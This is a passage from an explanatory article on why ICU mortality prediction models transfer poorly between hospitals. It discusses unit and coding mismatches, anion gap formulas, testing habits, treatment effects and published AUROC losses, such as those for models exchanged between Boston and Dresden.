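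Researchers usually shuffle all the years of MIMIC-III together before splitting the data, which hides much of this problem. Nestor and colleagues' random forest trained on the original items had an AUROC of 0.82 when tested this way, but averaged 0.76 when tested year by year.

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, studied the same switch by training models on 12,518 CareVue patients and testing them on 7,762 MetaVision patients, with inputs defined for both systems. Adding each patient's trends over 48 hours to the latest values improved predictions for the MetaVision patients, much as it did within a single system. Physiological information can therefore remain useful after a change of software if someone matches the codes.

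### Units and time stamps

Hospitals can record the same measurement in different units, so matching codes isn't enough. German laboratories often report glucose in millimoles per litre and American ones in milligrams per decilitre, so 7.6 in one hospital equals 137 in the other. A model trained in Boston would treat an unconverted 7.6 as a deadly low blood sugar. When Uddin and colleagues mapped eICU to MIMIC-IV, they found that nurses' charts stored each temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and that some oxygen settings were fractions and others percentages. Hospitals also reported C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, in two units that differ by a factor of ten. Uddin and colleagues had to convert those results one at a time.

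Some unit problems are hard to see because both hospitals use the same name for different quantities. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, compared 28 variables between MIMIC-IV, which comes from a Boston hospital, and a university hospital in Dresden, Germany. Urea nitrogen, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, averages 26.3 in Boston and 41.4 in Dresden. Worse kidney function in Dresden is an unlikely explanation, because creatinine, the other common kidney test, is lower there (1.07 against 1.43). The Dresden figures are probably for whole urea, which German laboratories usually report, and the Boston figures only for the nitrogen in it. Urea weighs 2.14 times as much as its nitrogen. Dividing the Dresden average by 2.14 gives 19.3, which makes the ratio of urea nitrogen to creatinine about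 18 in both hospitals. Without that correction, a model trained in Boston would overestimate kidney trouble in Dresden.

The time stamp on a laboratory result can also mean different things. It may record when the doctor ordered the test, when a nurse drew the blood or when the result appeared. Suppose a nurse draws blood 23.5 hours after admission and the result arrives an hour later. If the database stores the time of the draw, a model that predicts at 24 hours will include the result in testing, even though it wouldn't exist yet in live use. The model would then look more accurate in testing than it could be at the bedside.

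Systems also save data at different rates. eICU stores vital signs from the monitors every five minutes, while MIMIC-IV has roughly one charted value an hour. Over 48 hours, that makes 576 heart rates for a patient in eICU and about 48 for a patient in MIMIC-IV, even if both were on a monitor the whole time. Uddin and colleagues, whose model counts measurements, kept only the first value from each hour in eICU. Otherwise the model would have treated the higher counts, which come from a software setting, as a sign of extremely close observation.

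### Diagnoses

A diagnosis in a database may come from one of three sources. For an APACHE score, staff choose one main reason for admission from a fixed list during the first day. Doctors and nurses may also enter diagnoses at the bedside as they make them, as they did for many of the diagnoses in eICU. Billing codes, the main source in MIMIC, date from discharge, so they leak later events into the model's predictions. The code for kidney failure, for example, may describe something that happened on the fifth day. A model trained on billing codes would predict too little risk at a hospital that supplies first-day diagnoses instead, because those diagnoses include fewer complications.

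Shi, Shen and Li (2023), in *Early prediction of acute kidney injury in patients with gastrointestinal bleeding*, give figures that suggest how much the source of a diagnosis might matter. Among patients with bleeding in the gut who didn't develop a kidney injury, the share with each condition was:

| Condition | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Liver disease | 13% | 37% |
| Congestive heart failure | 14% | 27% |
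| Disturbed heart rhythm | 16% | 36% |
| High blood pressure | 53% | 32% |

The Boston patients were sicker by every severity score, which could explain the first three rows but hardly the last. Billing rules may explain the last row. High blood pressure combined with kidney or heart disease has its own billing codes, so a search for the plain high blood pressure code misses many of the sickest patients. A model could then wrongly learn that high blood pressure lowers the risk of death.

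Billing codes also changed when US hospitals moved from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10) on 1 October 2015, in the middle of the period that MIMIC-IV covers and near the end of eICU. A model that identifies chronic illness only from ICD-9 codes would detect none in patients admitted after the change. Conversion tables help, but some definitions changed too. ICD-9 counts a heart attack as acute for eight weeks and the American version of ICD-10 for four, so a heart attack six weeks before admission is acute under ICD-9 but old under ICD-10.

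### Coma scores, ventilation and urine output

The Glasgow Coma Scale runs from 3, for no response, to 15, for a fully alert patient. Sedated patients can't respond, so depending on the hospital, staff may chart a 3, keep the last score from before sedation, or leave the score blank. Bohlen and colleagues found more scores of 3 in Dresden than in Boston, possibly because of how Dresden staff score sedated patients, and the score was a weaker predictor of death in Dresden. If a model learned from patients with brain injuries that a 3 indicates a high risk of death, it would also predict a high risk for a patient scored 3 while still under anaesthetic after routine heart surgery.

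To define ventilation, researchers have to decide whether a tight-fitting mask counts, and whether a patient who spends four hours off the machine and then goes back on it has had one episode or two. Some databases record when ventilation starts and stops, while others have only scattered machine settings, so researchers must infer the episodes. A model that uses hours on the ventilator could then treat the same care as a sign of one long illness at one hospital and two short ones at another. Pike dropped both ventilation and coma scores because it lacked definitions that fitted both MIMIC-III and eICU.

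Blanks in the related record of how much oxygen a patient breathes can mislead a model. In Dresden, staff apparently enter 21%, the share of oxygen in ordinary air, for patients who aren't on a ventilator. Nearly every patient therefore has a value, and the average is 31%. In Boston, 46% of patients have no value, and the average for the rest is 55%. Bohlen and colleagues found that models trained in Boston linked a lower percentage of inhaled oxygen to a higher risk of death, while those trained in Dresden linked it to a lower risk. A Boston model used in Dresden would therefore tend to predict a higher risk for patients who are well enough to breathe ordinary air.

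Urine output is measured over a period, so the recorded values depend on when staff chart them. One nurse may chart 50 ml every hour, and another 400 ml at the end of an eight-hour shift. A model that uses the lowest entry would use 50 ml in the first case and 400 ml in the second, though the kidneys are working equally well. A model that adds up the first 24 hours could miss most of a shift's output if the nurse charts the last total just after the cut-off. The model's total would then be about a third too low, and low urine output is a warning sign of kidney failure.

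### Why the average anion gap is 14 in Boston and 6 in Dresden

Laboratories calculate the anion gap, an indicator of unmeasured acids in the blood, from other test results. In a MIMIC-IV sample that Yang, Jo and colleagues (2024) studied in *Dynamics of serum anion gaps with in-hospital mortality*, 13% of patients in the lowest third of anion gaps died in hospital, compared with 37% in the highest third. Models therefore tend to give weight to the anion gap. In the comparison by Bohlen and colleagues, it averages 14.07 in Boston and 6.16 in Dresden. If the values at each hospital follow a bell curve, about nine in ten Dresden values would be in Boston's lowest tenth.

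Laboratories use two formulas, and AMBOSS's *Anion gap*, a medical reference page, gives a normal range for each:

anion gap = sodium − (chloride + bicarbonate), normally 6 to 12

anion gap = sodium + potassium − (chloride + bicarbonate), normally 10 to 16

An average of 6 is normal under the first formula and an average of 14 under the second. Bohlen and colleagues don't give the formula that either hospital used, and chloride isn't among their 28 variables. But their other averages make it possible to work out what chloride would have to be under each formula:

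| | Boston | Dresden |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 138.4 | 138.8 |
| Potassium | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Bicarbonate | 23.4 | 26.1 |
| Recorded anion gap | 14.1 | 6.2 |
| Patients with no recorded anion gap | 0.8% | 72% |
| Implied chloride, if the formula includes potassium | 105.1 | 110.7 |
| Implied chloride, if it leaves potassium out | 101.0 | 106.6 |

Chloride averaged about 104 in Yang and colleagues' MIMIC-IV patients, which fits an anion gap formula that includes potassium. Their recorded anion gaps are also within about one point of that formula's result and more than three points above the result without potassium. In Dresden, including potassium would imply an average chloride of 110.7, well above the normal range, so the laboratory there probably leaves it out. This is less certain because only 28% of the Dresden patients have a recorded anion gap, and their sodium and bicarbonate may differ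 from those of the other patients.

If this is right, the difference in formula accounts for about 4 of the 8 points. Without potassium, Boston's average would be 9.9, still 3.7 above Dresden's. Higher bicarbonate in Dresden accounts for 2.7 of those points, which suggests that patients there really had less acid in their blood, as one might expect in a surgical unit. The remaining point could come from the patients or the equipment. *Potential Inaccuracies in Chloride Measurements in Patients with Severe Metabolic Acidosis* (2012) reports that central laboratory machines give lower chloride readings than the blood gas analysers often found in ICUs, and a lower chloride reading makes the gap larger.

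The effect on a prediction can be large. Suppose a Boston model adds 0.1 to the log-odds of death for each point of the anion gap. Leaving out potassium would lower a Dresden patient's predicted risk from 20% to 14% with no change in the patient. Adding each patient's own potassium would correct the formula and keep the real difference in acidity, which should lower the risk. Shifting Dresden's average up to Boston's would wrongly remove that difference.

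The same problem probably affects tests on eICU. Among the patients with gut bleeding studied by Shi and colleagues, the first anion gap was about 3 points lower in eICU than in MIMIC-IV, whether or not they developed a kidney injury. The MIMIC-IV patients, who were treated in Boston, were sicker, which could explain the difference, but the eICU average would also be lower if some of its hospitals left potassium out of the formula. At least one large US hospital does leave it out, according to *Data on the clinical, analytical, and laboratory factors*, which used records from Iowa.

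### Harmonising one variable

Harmonisation means mapping different hospitals' records to common variables, units and definitions. For blood glucose, it might go as follows:

1. Define the variable, for example as blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre during the first 24 hours in the ICU.
2. Find every local item that might contain it. In MetaVision, Nestor and colleagues found three: a fingerstick test, a serum test and a whole-blood test.
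3. Decide which items belong together. Nestor and colleagues merged all three, which leaves fewer gaps. Uddin and colleagues kept fingerstick glucose as its own variable, which preserves any difference between the methods.
4. Convert the units. For the Dresden data, this means multiplying by 18.
5. Remove impossible values. Uddin and colleagues accepted fingerstick results in eICU between 10 and 1,500.
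6. Count time from admission to the ICU and reduce the readings to the same frequency at each hospital.
7. Compare the results between hospitals, including the share of patients with a value, the number of values per patient, and the low, middle and high values.

After conversion, glucose averages 136.7 in Boston and 138.2 in Dresden, so the mapping is probably right. Comparing averages could also have revealed the urea problem. Checking only whether the ranges overlap would miss it. Bohlen and colleagues found that the ranges of the variables in their two hospitals overlapped by more than 90%, but overlap shows only that a value is possible in both places. Similar averages don't guarantee that a variable means the same thing at both hospitals, either. Albumin, a blood protein, averaged 3.2 in Boston and 3.0 in Dresden, yet models trained in Boston linked high albumin to survival and those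 trained in Dresden linked it to death.

### Tools that share the work

Mapping dozens of variables by hand takes a long time, and two teams working separately will make different choices. *ricu*, a free package for the programming language R, stores these choices in a dictionary. For each clinical concept, the dictionary lists the matching items, units and plausible limits in each of the main open ICU databases. YAIB (Yet Another ICU Benchmark) builds on *ricu* by adding standard rules for choosing patients, defining outcomes and training models, so that researchers can compare results across databases.

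*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) used version 2.1 of CLIF, the common format for ICU records, for 122,251 hospital stays from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and the Boston hospital. Experts mapped each site's laboratory and vital-sign codes to a minimum set of common ones. To avoid the time-stamp problem described above, the researchers dated each laboratory order from when it was made and each result from when it became available. They note that automatic mapping can still do substantially worse than mapping by experts, the same pattern that Nestor and colleagues saw in 2019.

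### What harmonisation cannot recover

Researchers can recalculate a measurement such as the anion gap under a common definition if the hospital stored its components, but they often can't if it stored only the result. For example, they can't tell from a charted coma score of 3 how a sedated patient would have responded when awake.

Other facts are missing altogether. Of the four databases that Rockenschaub and colleagues harmonised, the two European ones have no information on race. Amsterdam gives only age groups, so the researchers used the middle of each group. HiRID doesn't record the type of ICU, and it identifies stays but not patients, so nobody can tell whether two stays belong to the same person. Uddin and colleagues left out drugs partly because they couldn't harmonise the medication records of MIMIC-IV and eICU.

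Their results also suggest that a missing fact can make a model's predictions worse. Staff had charted a coma score in 99% of the Boston stays but only 65% of those in eICU. In eICU, the model's AUROC was 0.852 for patients with a score and 0.775 for those without one. The two groups differ in other ways, so the missing score may not explain the whole gap. But APACHE IVa, a version of the APACHE score that uses its own neurological assessment, did about equally well in both groups (0.788 and 0.795). Patients without a charted coma score were therefore probably no harder to rank by risk for a model that had the neurological information.

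Models still lose accuracy at other hospitals even when experts carefully map the data to a common format. On the CLIF data of Burkhart and colleagues, gradient boosting models had an average AUROC of 0.793 at the hospitals that trained them and 0.715 at the others, across 12 outcomes that included death. Differences in patients, testing, treatment, and whatever the common format failed to capture could all have contributed to the drop.

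## How do local habits of testing and treatment enter the predictions?

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, so doctors use it to judge how dangerous an infection or shock is. In the data that Bohlen and colleagues compared, 40% of the Boston patients in MIMIC-IV had no lactate result from their first day in the ICU, while in Dresden the figure was 0.3%. Respiratory rate, by contrast, was missing for 0.2% of patients in Boston and 42% in Dresden.

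The Dresden patients were in surgical and anaesthetic units, where staff probably take a blood gas sample from almost everyone, and many blood gas machines report lactate automatically. The oxygen and carbon dioxide pressures from such samples are also missing for fewer than 1% of patients in Dresden, but for more than half in Boston. Blood pH is missing for almost half of the Dresden patients even though the same machines measure it, so some gaps must have another cause, such as what the software stores.

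Lactate averaged 2.16 in Boston and 1.48 in Dresden. Boston's average is higher partly because it leaves out the 40% of patients whose doctors saw no need for the test. But to bring Boston's average down to 1.48, those patients would need to average about 0.46, which is lower than in most healthy people. The Boston patients were therefore probably sicker as well.

### Why ordering a test predicts death

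Doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about. They may be worried by something the model's inputs don't describe, such as grey skin or new confusion. If the inputs include whether and when staff did a test, they carry some information about the doctor's judgement, whatever the result was. Statisticians call this informative missingness, because the absence of a test result itself helps to predict the outcome.

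Researchers had measured the link between testing and patients' health well before the current models. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients with severe illness (class four on a standard fitness scale) had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients (class one). A study that keeps only patients with complete records will therefore tend to select sick ones. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined 272 common tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For some tests, the time between two orders predicted three-year survival better than the results did.

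Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019), in *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, looked for the same effect in MIMIC-III. They coded whether staff had done each of 36 laboratory tests on a patient that day. A logistic regression on these yes-or-no inputs alone predicted death within 30 days of leaving the ICU with an AUROC of 0.68. Adding the inputs to the test results raised the AUROC by at most 0.043, so the results already contained much of the same information.

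When every patient gets a test, the fact that it was done can't separate those who will die from those who won't. On the first day, the tests whose use was most closely linked with death were liver tests, which most of the patients did not have. On the second and third days, they were mainly blood gas tests.

Staff order tests for reasons other than worry about a patient. Pradhan, Haug and Abu Hussein (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, counted lactate tests in 15,601 Boston patients with sepsis. After adjusting for other differences between patients, they found that each extra point on the SOFA score, which measures organ failure, went with about 10% more tests per day. A planned admission went with 70% more, about as much as five or six SOFA points. Many patients with planned admissions had presumably just had surgery, after which staff draw blood on a schedule. Frequent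 lactate testing in Boston can therefore mark either a patient in danger or one who is recovering normally, and a model without the type of admission as an input can't distinguish the two.

Early testing can even be associated with better survival. In *Early lactate measurement is associated with better outcomes in septic patients* (2019), each hour's delay in the first lactate test was associated with 4% higher odds of death within 28 days. *Impact on outcomes of measuring lactates prior to ICU* (2022) links a lactate test in the three hours before ICU admission to lower hospital mortality, presumably because those patients were treated sooner. Neither result proves that testing saves lives, since units that test early may also do other things well. But they show that a lactate order doesn't have a fixed meaning that a model could learn at one hospital and apply at all others.

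### When a protocol orders the test for everyone

Suppose doctors at one hospital test 60% of patients for lactate, and 10% of the tested patients die, compared with 3% of the others. A model whose only input is whether a patient was tested will learn these two risks and have an AUROC of 0.63.

A second hospital has identical patients and equally good care, but its nurses follow a protocol to test everyone on arrival, so the model gives every patient a risk of 10%. It predicts 100 deaths among 1,000 patients, of whom 72 die, so the SMR is 0.72. The model's AUROC falls to 0.5.

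A real model would also have the lactate result, and a normal result would lower the predicted risk of many patients whom the first hospital would not have tested. This corrects only part of the error, because the first hospital's doctors measured lactate when they were worried about a patient, while the second hospital may also test patients nobody was worried about. Those patients are less likely to die than patients at the first hospital with the same normal result. This is a conditional shift, because the risk for a given set of inputs has changed.

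Leaving out the yes-or-no inputs doesn't remove testing habits from a model. Developers still have to fill in missing results, and if they use the average of the tested patients, a decision tree can learn that a lactate of exactly 2.16 means nobody did the test. A common alternative is to use a normal value, but Pradhan and colleagues warn that this probably introduces bias. Summaries such as the lowest blood pressure also depend on testing habits, because a patient measured fifty times will usually have a lower minimum than the same patient measured five times.

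Testing habits can also change within a hospital over time. Sharafoddini and colleagues found lactate missing for more than 60% of the Boston patients in MIMIC-III, while a study of the newer MIMIC-IV data found it missing for 40%. The two studies selected their patients differently, so a change in practice may explain only part of the drop.

You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, point out that hospitals can differ both in how many patients lack a measurement and in how large a model's errors are for those patients. A hospital that knows only its share of missing values therefore knows little about the size of those errors, which also matters for prediction intervals that allow for missing data.

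### Trends transfer better than observation patterns

Pike tested separately how well physiological information and observation patterns transfer between hospitals. The models predicted death in hospital for patients still in the ICU after 48 hours, using five sets of inputs, each adding to the one before. The numbers below are for the versions Pike could build in both the Boston data and eICU.

| Set | Inputs | What it adds |
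|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | Fixed facts and the latest values of six physiological variables |
| Snapshot | 41 | More single values, such as other latest measurements and urine output |
| Trends | 325 | How severe, how variable and in what direction the measurements were over 48 hours |
| Observation patterns | 500 | How often and when staff took measurements |
| Rich summary | 893 | More summaries of both kinds |

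Pike trained the models on the 7,762 MetaVision patients from Boston and tested them separately on 21,682 Boston patients from 2013 or later and 43,878 patients from 204 eICU hospitals. The death rates were similar, at 12.9% in the training group, 13.7% in the later Boston group and 12.3% in eICU.

The main measure was log loss, the average of −log(the probability the model gave to the actual outcome), where lower is better. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% adds 1.61 to the total if they die and 0.22 if they survive. A model that gave every eICU patient the average risk of 12.3% would have a log loss of 0.373. The snapshot model reached 0.309, and adding trends lowered this to 0.294.

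The table shows how log loss changed with each addition, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Test group | Adding trends | Adding observation patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Later Boston patients | −0.0136 (−0.0155 to −0.0115) | −0.0056 (−0.0071 to −0.0042) |
| eICU, every patient weighted equally | −0.0145 (−0.0170 to −0.0120) | +0.0011 (−0.0009 to +0.0036) |
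| eICU, every hospital weighted equally | −0.0139 (−0.0178 to −0.0100) | +0.0034 (+0.0004 to +0.0064) |

Trends helped about as much in eICU as in Boston. They raised the AUROC from 0.849 to 0.870 in the later Boston patients and from 0.790 to 0.819 in eICU. Adding observation patterns raised it further in Boston, to 0.876, but lowered it slightly in eICU, to 0.818. When every hospital counted equally, observation patterns made the predictions slightly worse, which suggests that they worked less well at hospitals with few patients in the data. Among the 79 eICU hospitals with enough patients and deaths for a separate comparison, trends improved the predictions at 91% and observation patterns at 57%.

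The result for trends is also more stable than the one for observation patterns. Pike refitted the models 30 times on random resamples of the training patients. Trends improved the eICU predictions all 30 times, and observation patterns improved them 11 times. But the benefit of trends depends on the type of model. Trends also improved the eICU predictions of three other methods based on decision trees, while those of a logistic regression got worse as the number of inputs grew.

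By contrast, models trained on eICU predicted better with observation patterns than without them, both at eICU hospitals left out of the training and in Boston. Log loss improved by 0.0040 at the left-out eICU hospitals, 0.0054 in the MetaVision patients and 0.0038 in the later Boston patients. The improvement in Boston persisted when Pike cut the training group to 7,762 patients. Adding the later Boston patients to the original training group made it almost four times as large, but observation patterns brought no clear benefit in eICU with this larger group.

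These results suggest that the variety of testing habits in the training data matters more than the number of patients. A model trained on many hospitals can't do well by relying on one hospital's protocol, so it has to use patterns that hold in most of them. But eICU also differs from Boston in its patients and treatments, and Pike ran the reverse test as a follow-up to the main analysis. The reverse test is stronger evidence that observation patterns can transfer than it is for any explanation of why they do.

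The models were less well calibrated in later patients at the Boston hospital where they were developed than in eICU, although they ranked the Boston patients better. With observation patterns included, the calibration intercept was 0.467 in Boston and 0.018 in eICU, and the slopes were 1.25 and 1.11. If Pike estimated the intercept and slope together, the Boston figures mean that a predicted risk of 5% should have been about 4%, and one of 40% about 49%. A hospital that keeps using its own model for years therefore can't assume that the predicted risks remain accurate.

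Pike cites two other 2026 studies that also count against using observation patterns. Yamamoto, Wu and colleagues, in *Observation-process features are associated with larger domain shift in sepsis mortality prediction*, compared MIMIC-IV with eICU and found that models for patients with sepsis transferred less well when they used such inputs. Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *From predictive signal to deployable value*, found that these inputs added little beyond trends when predicting acute kidney injury in the ICU. Together with Pike's main result, these findings are a good reason to distrust observation patterns learned at a single hospital, but a weaker reason to distrust those learned at many.

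### The timing of measurements

Pike also removed measurements from the eICU records to see how much the Boston models depended on them. In one experiment, each patient kept about a quarter of their measurements, either chosen at random or spread across the 48 hours. Spreading them out lowered log loss by 0.007 for the model with trends and by 0.043 for the model with observation patterns. The number kept was the same in both cases, so counting measurements isn't enough to describe a hospital's habits.

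In another experiment, Pike deleted everything from the last 12 hours, as might happen if the link between the monitors and the database failed. This raised log loss by 0.007 for the model with trends and 0.032 for the one with observation patterns, compared with deleting the same number of measurements at random. The second increase is about half the snapshot model's improvement over giving everyone the average risk. A model that uses observation patterns can treat data lost to a broken connection as a sign that nobody was worried about the patient.

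Models trained within eICU had a similar weakness. Observation patterns improved log loss by 0.0040 on complete records, but by only 0.0007 when half of the measurements remained, and they worsened it by 0.0050 when a quarter remained. Retraining on equally sparse records restored the benefit but made the models worse on complete records, by 0.004 after training on half of the measurements and by 0.018 after training on a quarter. A model adapted to sparse measurement may therefore predict less well at a hospital that measures frequently.

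These experiments removed measurements without regard to the patient's condition. Hospital staff would probably skip measurements on their most stable patients first, so the effects in practice could be smaller or larger.

### How treatment changes the meaning of a normal value

Vasopressors are drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise a dangerously low blood pressure. A patient's blood pressure can therefore be normal because their circulation is healthy or because they are receiving one of these drugs. A ventilator can similarly keep blood oxygen normal. Among the Boston sepsis patients whom Pradhan and colleagues studied, 59% received vasopressors and 57% were on a ventilator.

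Hospitals differ in how low they let blood pressure fall before they start the drugs. Suppose that two hospitals each have 1,000 patients of three kinds:

- 700 have a mean blood pressure of 70 without drugs and a 5% risk of death.
- 200 would have a pressure of 60 without drugs and have a 15% risk.
- 100 would have a pressure of 50 without drugs and have a 45% risk.

For simplicity, suppose that the drug raises the pressure to 70 but doesn't change the risk. At each hospital, 110 patients die. The first hospital treats everyone whose pressure is below 65, so all 1,000 patients have a reading of 70, 300 of them because of the drug. The second hospital treats only patients whose pressure is below 55. It has 800 patients with a reading of 70, of whom 100 are on the drug, and 200 untreated patients with a reading of 60.

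A model trained at the first hospital with blood pressure as its only input gives every patient there an 11% risk. If it also gives 11% to the second hospital's patients with a reading of 60, it still predicts the right number of deaths there, 110. But its AUROC is 0.5 at both hospitals, and it gives 11% to the second hospital's treated patients, whose real risk is 45%.

If the model also has an input for vasopressors, it learns a risk of 5% for untreated patients and 25% for treated ones, and its AUROC at the first hospital is 0.71. At the second hospital the AUROC is 0.67, so the input still helps to rank patients, but the predicted risks are too low for two groups. The model predicts 25% for the treated patients, who are sicker than the treated patients at the first hospital, and 5% for the 200 untreated patients with low blood pressure, whose real risk is 15%. It predicts 70 deaths in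 total, so the SMR is 1.57, and the second hospital's care looks poor even though it is just as good as the first's.

Bohlen and colleagues left out medications, treatment choices and reasons for admission because these are more likely to vary between hospitals. As the example shows, treatment still influences the predictions, because the inputs include blood pressures and oxygen levels that treatment has changed. Other researchers are looking for more detail about treatment. *Prognostic discrimination of SOFA-2 vs. SOFA-1* (2026) examines whether the intensity of vasopressor support adds information about death in sepsis. It uses MIMIC-IV for its main analysis and eICU for a test with a different endpoint, which makes results from the two databases harder to compare.

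### Limits on care

Some patients or their families decide with doctors to limit treatment. With a do-not-resuscitate order, staff will not try to restart the patient's heart if it stops, and with a switch to comfort care, they stop trying to prolong life. These decisions strongly predict death because doctors tend to discuss them when they expect a patient to die, and because withdrawing a ventilator often leads to death within hours.

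Hospitals have these discussions at different times. If one hospital usually holds them on the first day and another on the fourth, a model that predicts at 48 hours would have the order as a warning sign only at the first hospital. It would predict a lower risk for equally ill patients at the second. Some hospitals may also write the decision in a free-text note, which most models don't use.

Leaving these orders out causes a different error. A patient who has declined a ventilator may have the same laboratory results as one who wants full treatment, but is more likely to die. If the source hospital has many patients who decline treatment, a model without this input will overestimate the risk for those who want full treatment. If doctors then limit a patient's treatment because the predicted risk is high, their decision can contribute to the predicted death.

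### Whether to keep these inputs

There is a case for keeping records of testing and treatment as inputs, because they contain clinical judgement that is hard to get any other way. A nurse's concern may lead to extra measurements hours before a laboratory result turns abnormal. Pike's results for later Boston patients show that such inputs can still help at the same hospital years after training, and results from the models trained on eICU show that they can also help at a new hospital.

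Inputs that reflect local testing and treatment habits transfer poorly from a single hospital, which is one reason to drop them, but the case also depends on what the model is for. A doctor who ordered an extra lactate test already knows they are worried, so a predicted risk that rises because of the order tells them little. The problem is worse when managers compare units. A unit that orders more tests or puts more patients on ventilators will have more predicted deaths, and so a lower SMR, even if its patients are no sicker. It is usually better to leave inputs that the unit's own staff control out of these comparisons, although APACHE IV includes some treatments.

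Developers can also include observation patterns in training, then set them to the same fixed values for every patient when the model makes predictions. These inputs are meant to absorb the effect of local habits, so that the weights on blood pressure and laboratory results better reflect the illness itself. This works only if the model can separate the effects of local habits from those of illness, which is easier in a regression that adds its inputs than in a neural network that mixes them.

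A hospital with outcomes for its own patients can use them to estimate how much to rely on observation patterns. Pike used 10,909 eICU patients to combine the predictions of two Boston models, one with observation patterns and one with only trends. On complete records, the combination's log loss was 0.003 lower than that of the model with observation patterns after recalibration alone. In the more flexible version of the combination, the weight on the model with observation patterns fell from 0.50 with complete records to 0.26 with half of the measurements and 0.09 with a quarter.

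## How much accuracy do mortality models lose at a new hospital?

ICU prediction models lose about 0.04 of AUROC on average when researchers test them at a hospital that supplied none of the training data. This figure comes from the 2025 review by Rockenschaub and colleagues, who searched for studies published before mid-December 2023. Of the 572 studies they included, 84 (14.7%) had an external validation, and 82 of those reported an AUROC. The average change was −0.037 (95% interval −0.052 to −0.027). With that change, a model with an AUROC of 0.85 at its source hospital would have about 0.81 elsewhere, losing roughly a tenth of its advantage over guessing.

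Individual changes in AUROC ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. The AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The median loss was therefore just under 0.05, somewhat larger than the reviewers' average, probably because their statistical model gave less weight to small studies and extreme results. A loss of 0.05 is thus ordinary when a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere.

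The review covers sepsis, kidney injury, and respiratory and circulatory failure as well as death, which 329 of the 572 studies predicted. Mortality models showed no sign of transferring better than the others, even though a death is much harder to misrecord than the start of sepsis. The difference between the two groups was −0.003, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.019.

The true average loss could be smaller or larger than the review's estimate. When a study compared several algorithms, the reviewers recorded the one that had done best at the source hospital. Part of that algorithm's lead is usually luck and would disappear on any new patients, even at the same hospital, so this choice exaggerates the effect of changing hospitals. But teams that test their models externally may take more care to build models that transfer, in which case the 488 models without external tests would lose more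 accuracy. The evidence is also narrow, since 83% of the externally validated studies used MIMIC, eICU or both, and 43% used no other data.

Newer sepsis studies also rely heavily on MIMIC data. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of ICU patients with sepsis published up to April 2026. Of these, 69 used MIMIC data and 27 reported an external validation. One model of death within 28 days, for sepsis with respiratory failure, had an AUROC of 0.812 in MIMIC-IV and 0.714 in eICU. The MIMIC-IV figure is for the patients the model was trained on, so some of the drop would probably have appeared among new Boston patients too. A model for sepsis with liver injury had an AUROC of 0.856 in internal validation, 0.880 in MIMIC-III and 0.697 in eICU. Its developers counted the MIMIC-III and eICU tests as external,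 but MIMIC-III comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV, the usual training set. A third model, for sepsis with a clotting disorder, had similar AUROCs in MIMIC-IV (0.913) and eICU (0.923).

### Six models exchanged between Boston and Dresden

Bohlen and colleagues trained the same six kinds of model at two hospitals and tested each one at both, which makes their comparison unusually informative. They used 94,458 records from MIMIC-IV and data on 25,062 patients from Dresden, and described each patient by the averages of 28 variables over 24 hours. The models predicted death in the ICU, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission to the ICU within 72 hours of leaving it. For readmission, the averages covered the last 24 hours of the stay, and the models were also given its length.

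The two simple models were a logistic regression and a single decision tree. Two others were generalised additive models, which fit a separate curve for each variable and add up the results, so they can represent a risk that rises at both high and low values. The better of these two was the explainable boosting machine (EBM). The two complex models were gradient boosting and a neural network, which can also learn how variables act in combination.

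| | Death in the ICU | Stay of 7 days or more | Readmission within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, Boston | 7.3% | 14.3% | 6.5% |
| Frequency, Dresden | 5.7% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| Best local AUROC, Boston | 0.885 | 0.784 | 0.646 |
| Best local AUROC, Dresden | 0.897 | 0.737 | 0.642 |
| AUROC lost by Boston models in Dresden | 0.061 to 0.102 | 0.150 to 0.201 | 0.043 to 0.092 |
| AUROC lost by Dresden models in Boston | 0.065 to 0.115 | 0.008 to 0.089 | 0.012 to 0.096 |

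For death, the losses were similar in both directions. Logistic regression lost the least (0.061 and 0.065) and the neural network the most (0.102 and 0.115). A model that loses less can still rank patients worse at the new hospital if it started from a lower level. The EBM lost more than logistic regression but ranked patients best at the new hospital in both directions. For all three outcomes, the best imported model was either logistic regression or the EBM, never gradient boosting or the neural network.

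Predictions of length of stay transferred worst, at least from Boston to Dresden. The AUROC of gradient boosting fell from 0.784 to about 0.58, not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing. Length of stay depends partly on local discharge policy and on whether another ward has a bed, and the Dresden units were surgical. In the other direction, logistic regression lost only 0.008, but long stays were easier to predict in Boston, which hid most of the imported model's weakness. Its AUROC was at most 0.737 in Dresden and therefore at most 0.729 in Boston, where the best locally trained model reached 0.784.

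The readmission models lost a moderate amount of accuracy at new hospitals, but they weren't very accurate to begin with. The gradient boosting model trained in Boston had an AUROC of 0.646 there and about 0.55 in Dresden. Guessing gives 0.5, so the model lost more than 60% of its advantage over guessing. Bohlen and colleagues still call readmission the most consistently transferable of the three outcomes.

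Some of these losses probably come from recording differences that a hospital could correct, such as the mismatched urea nitrogen and anion gap values described earlier. Because the published losses include the effect of these mismatches, they are better evidence of how much accuracy a model loses after ordinary data preparation than of how much it would still lose after careful preparation.

### How many local patients make the Boston data unnecessary

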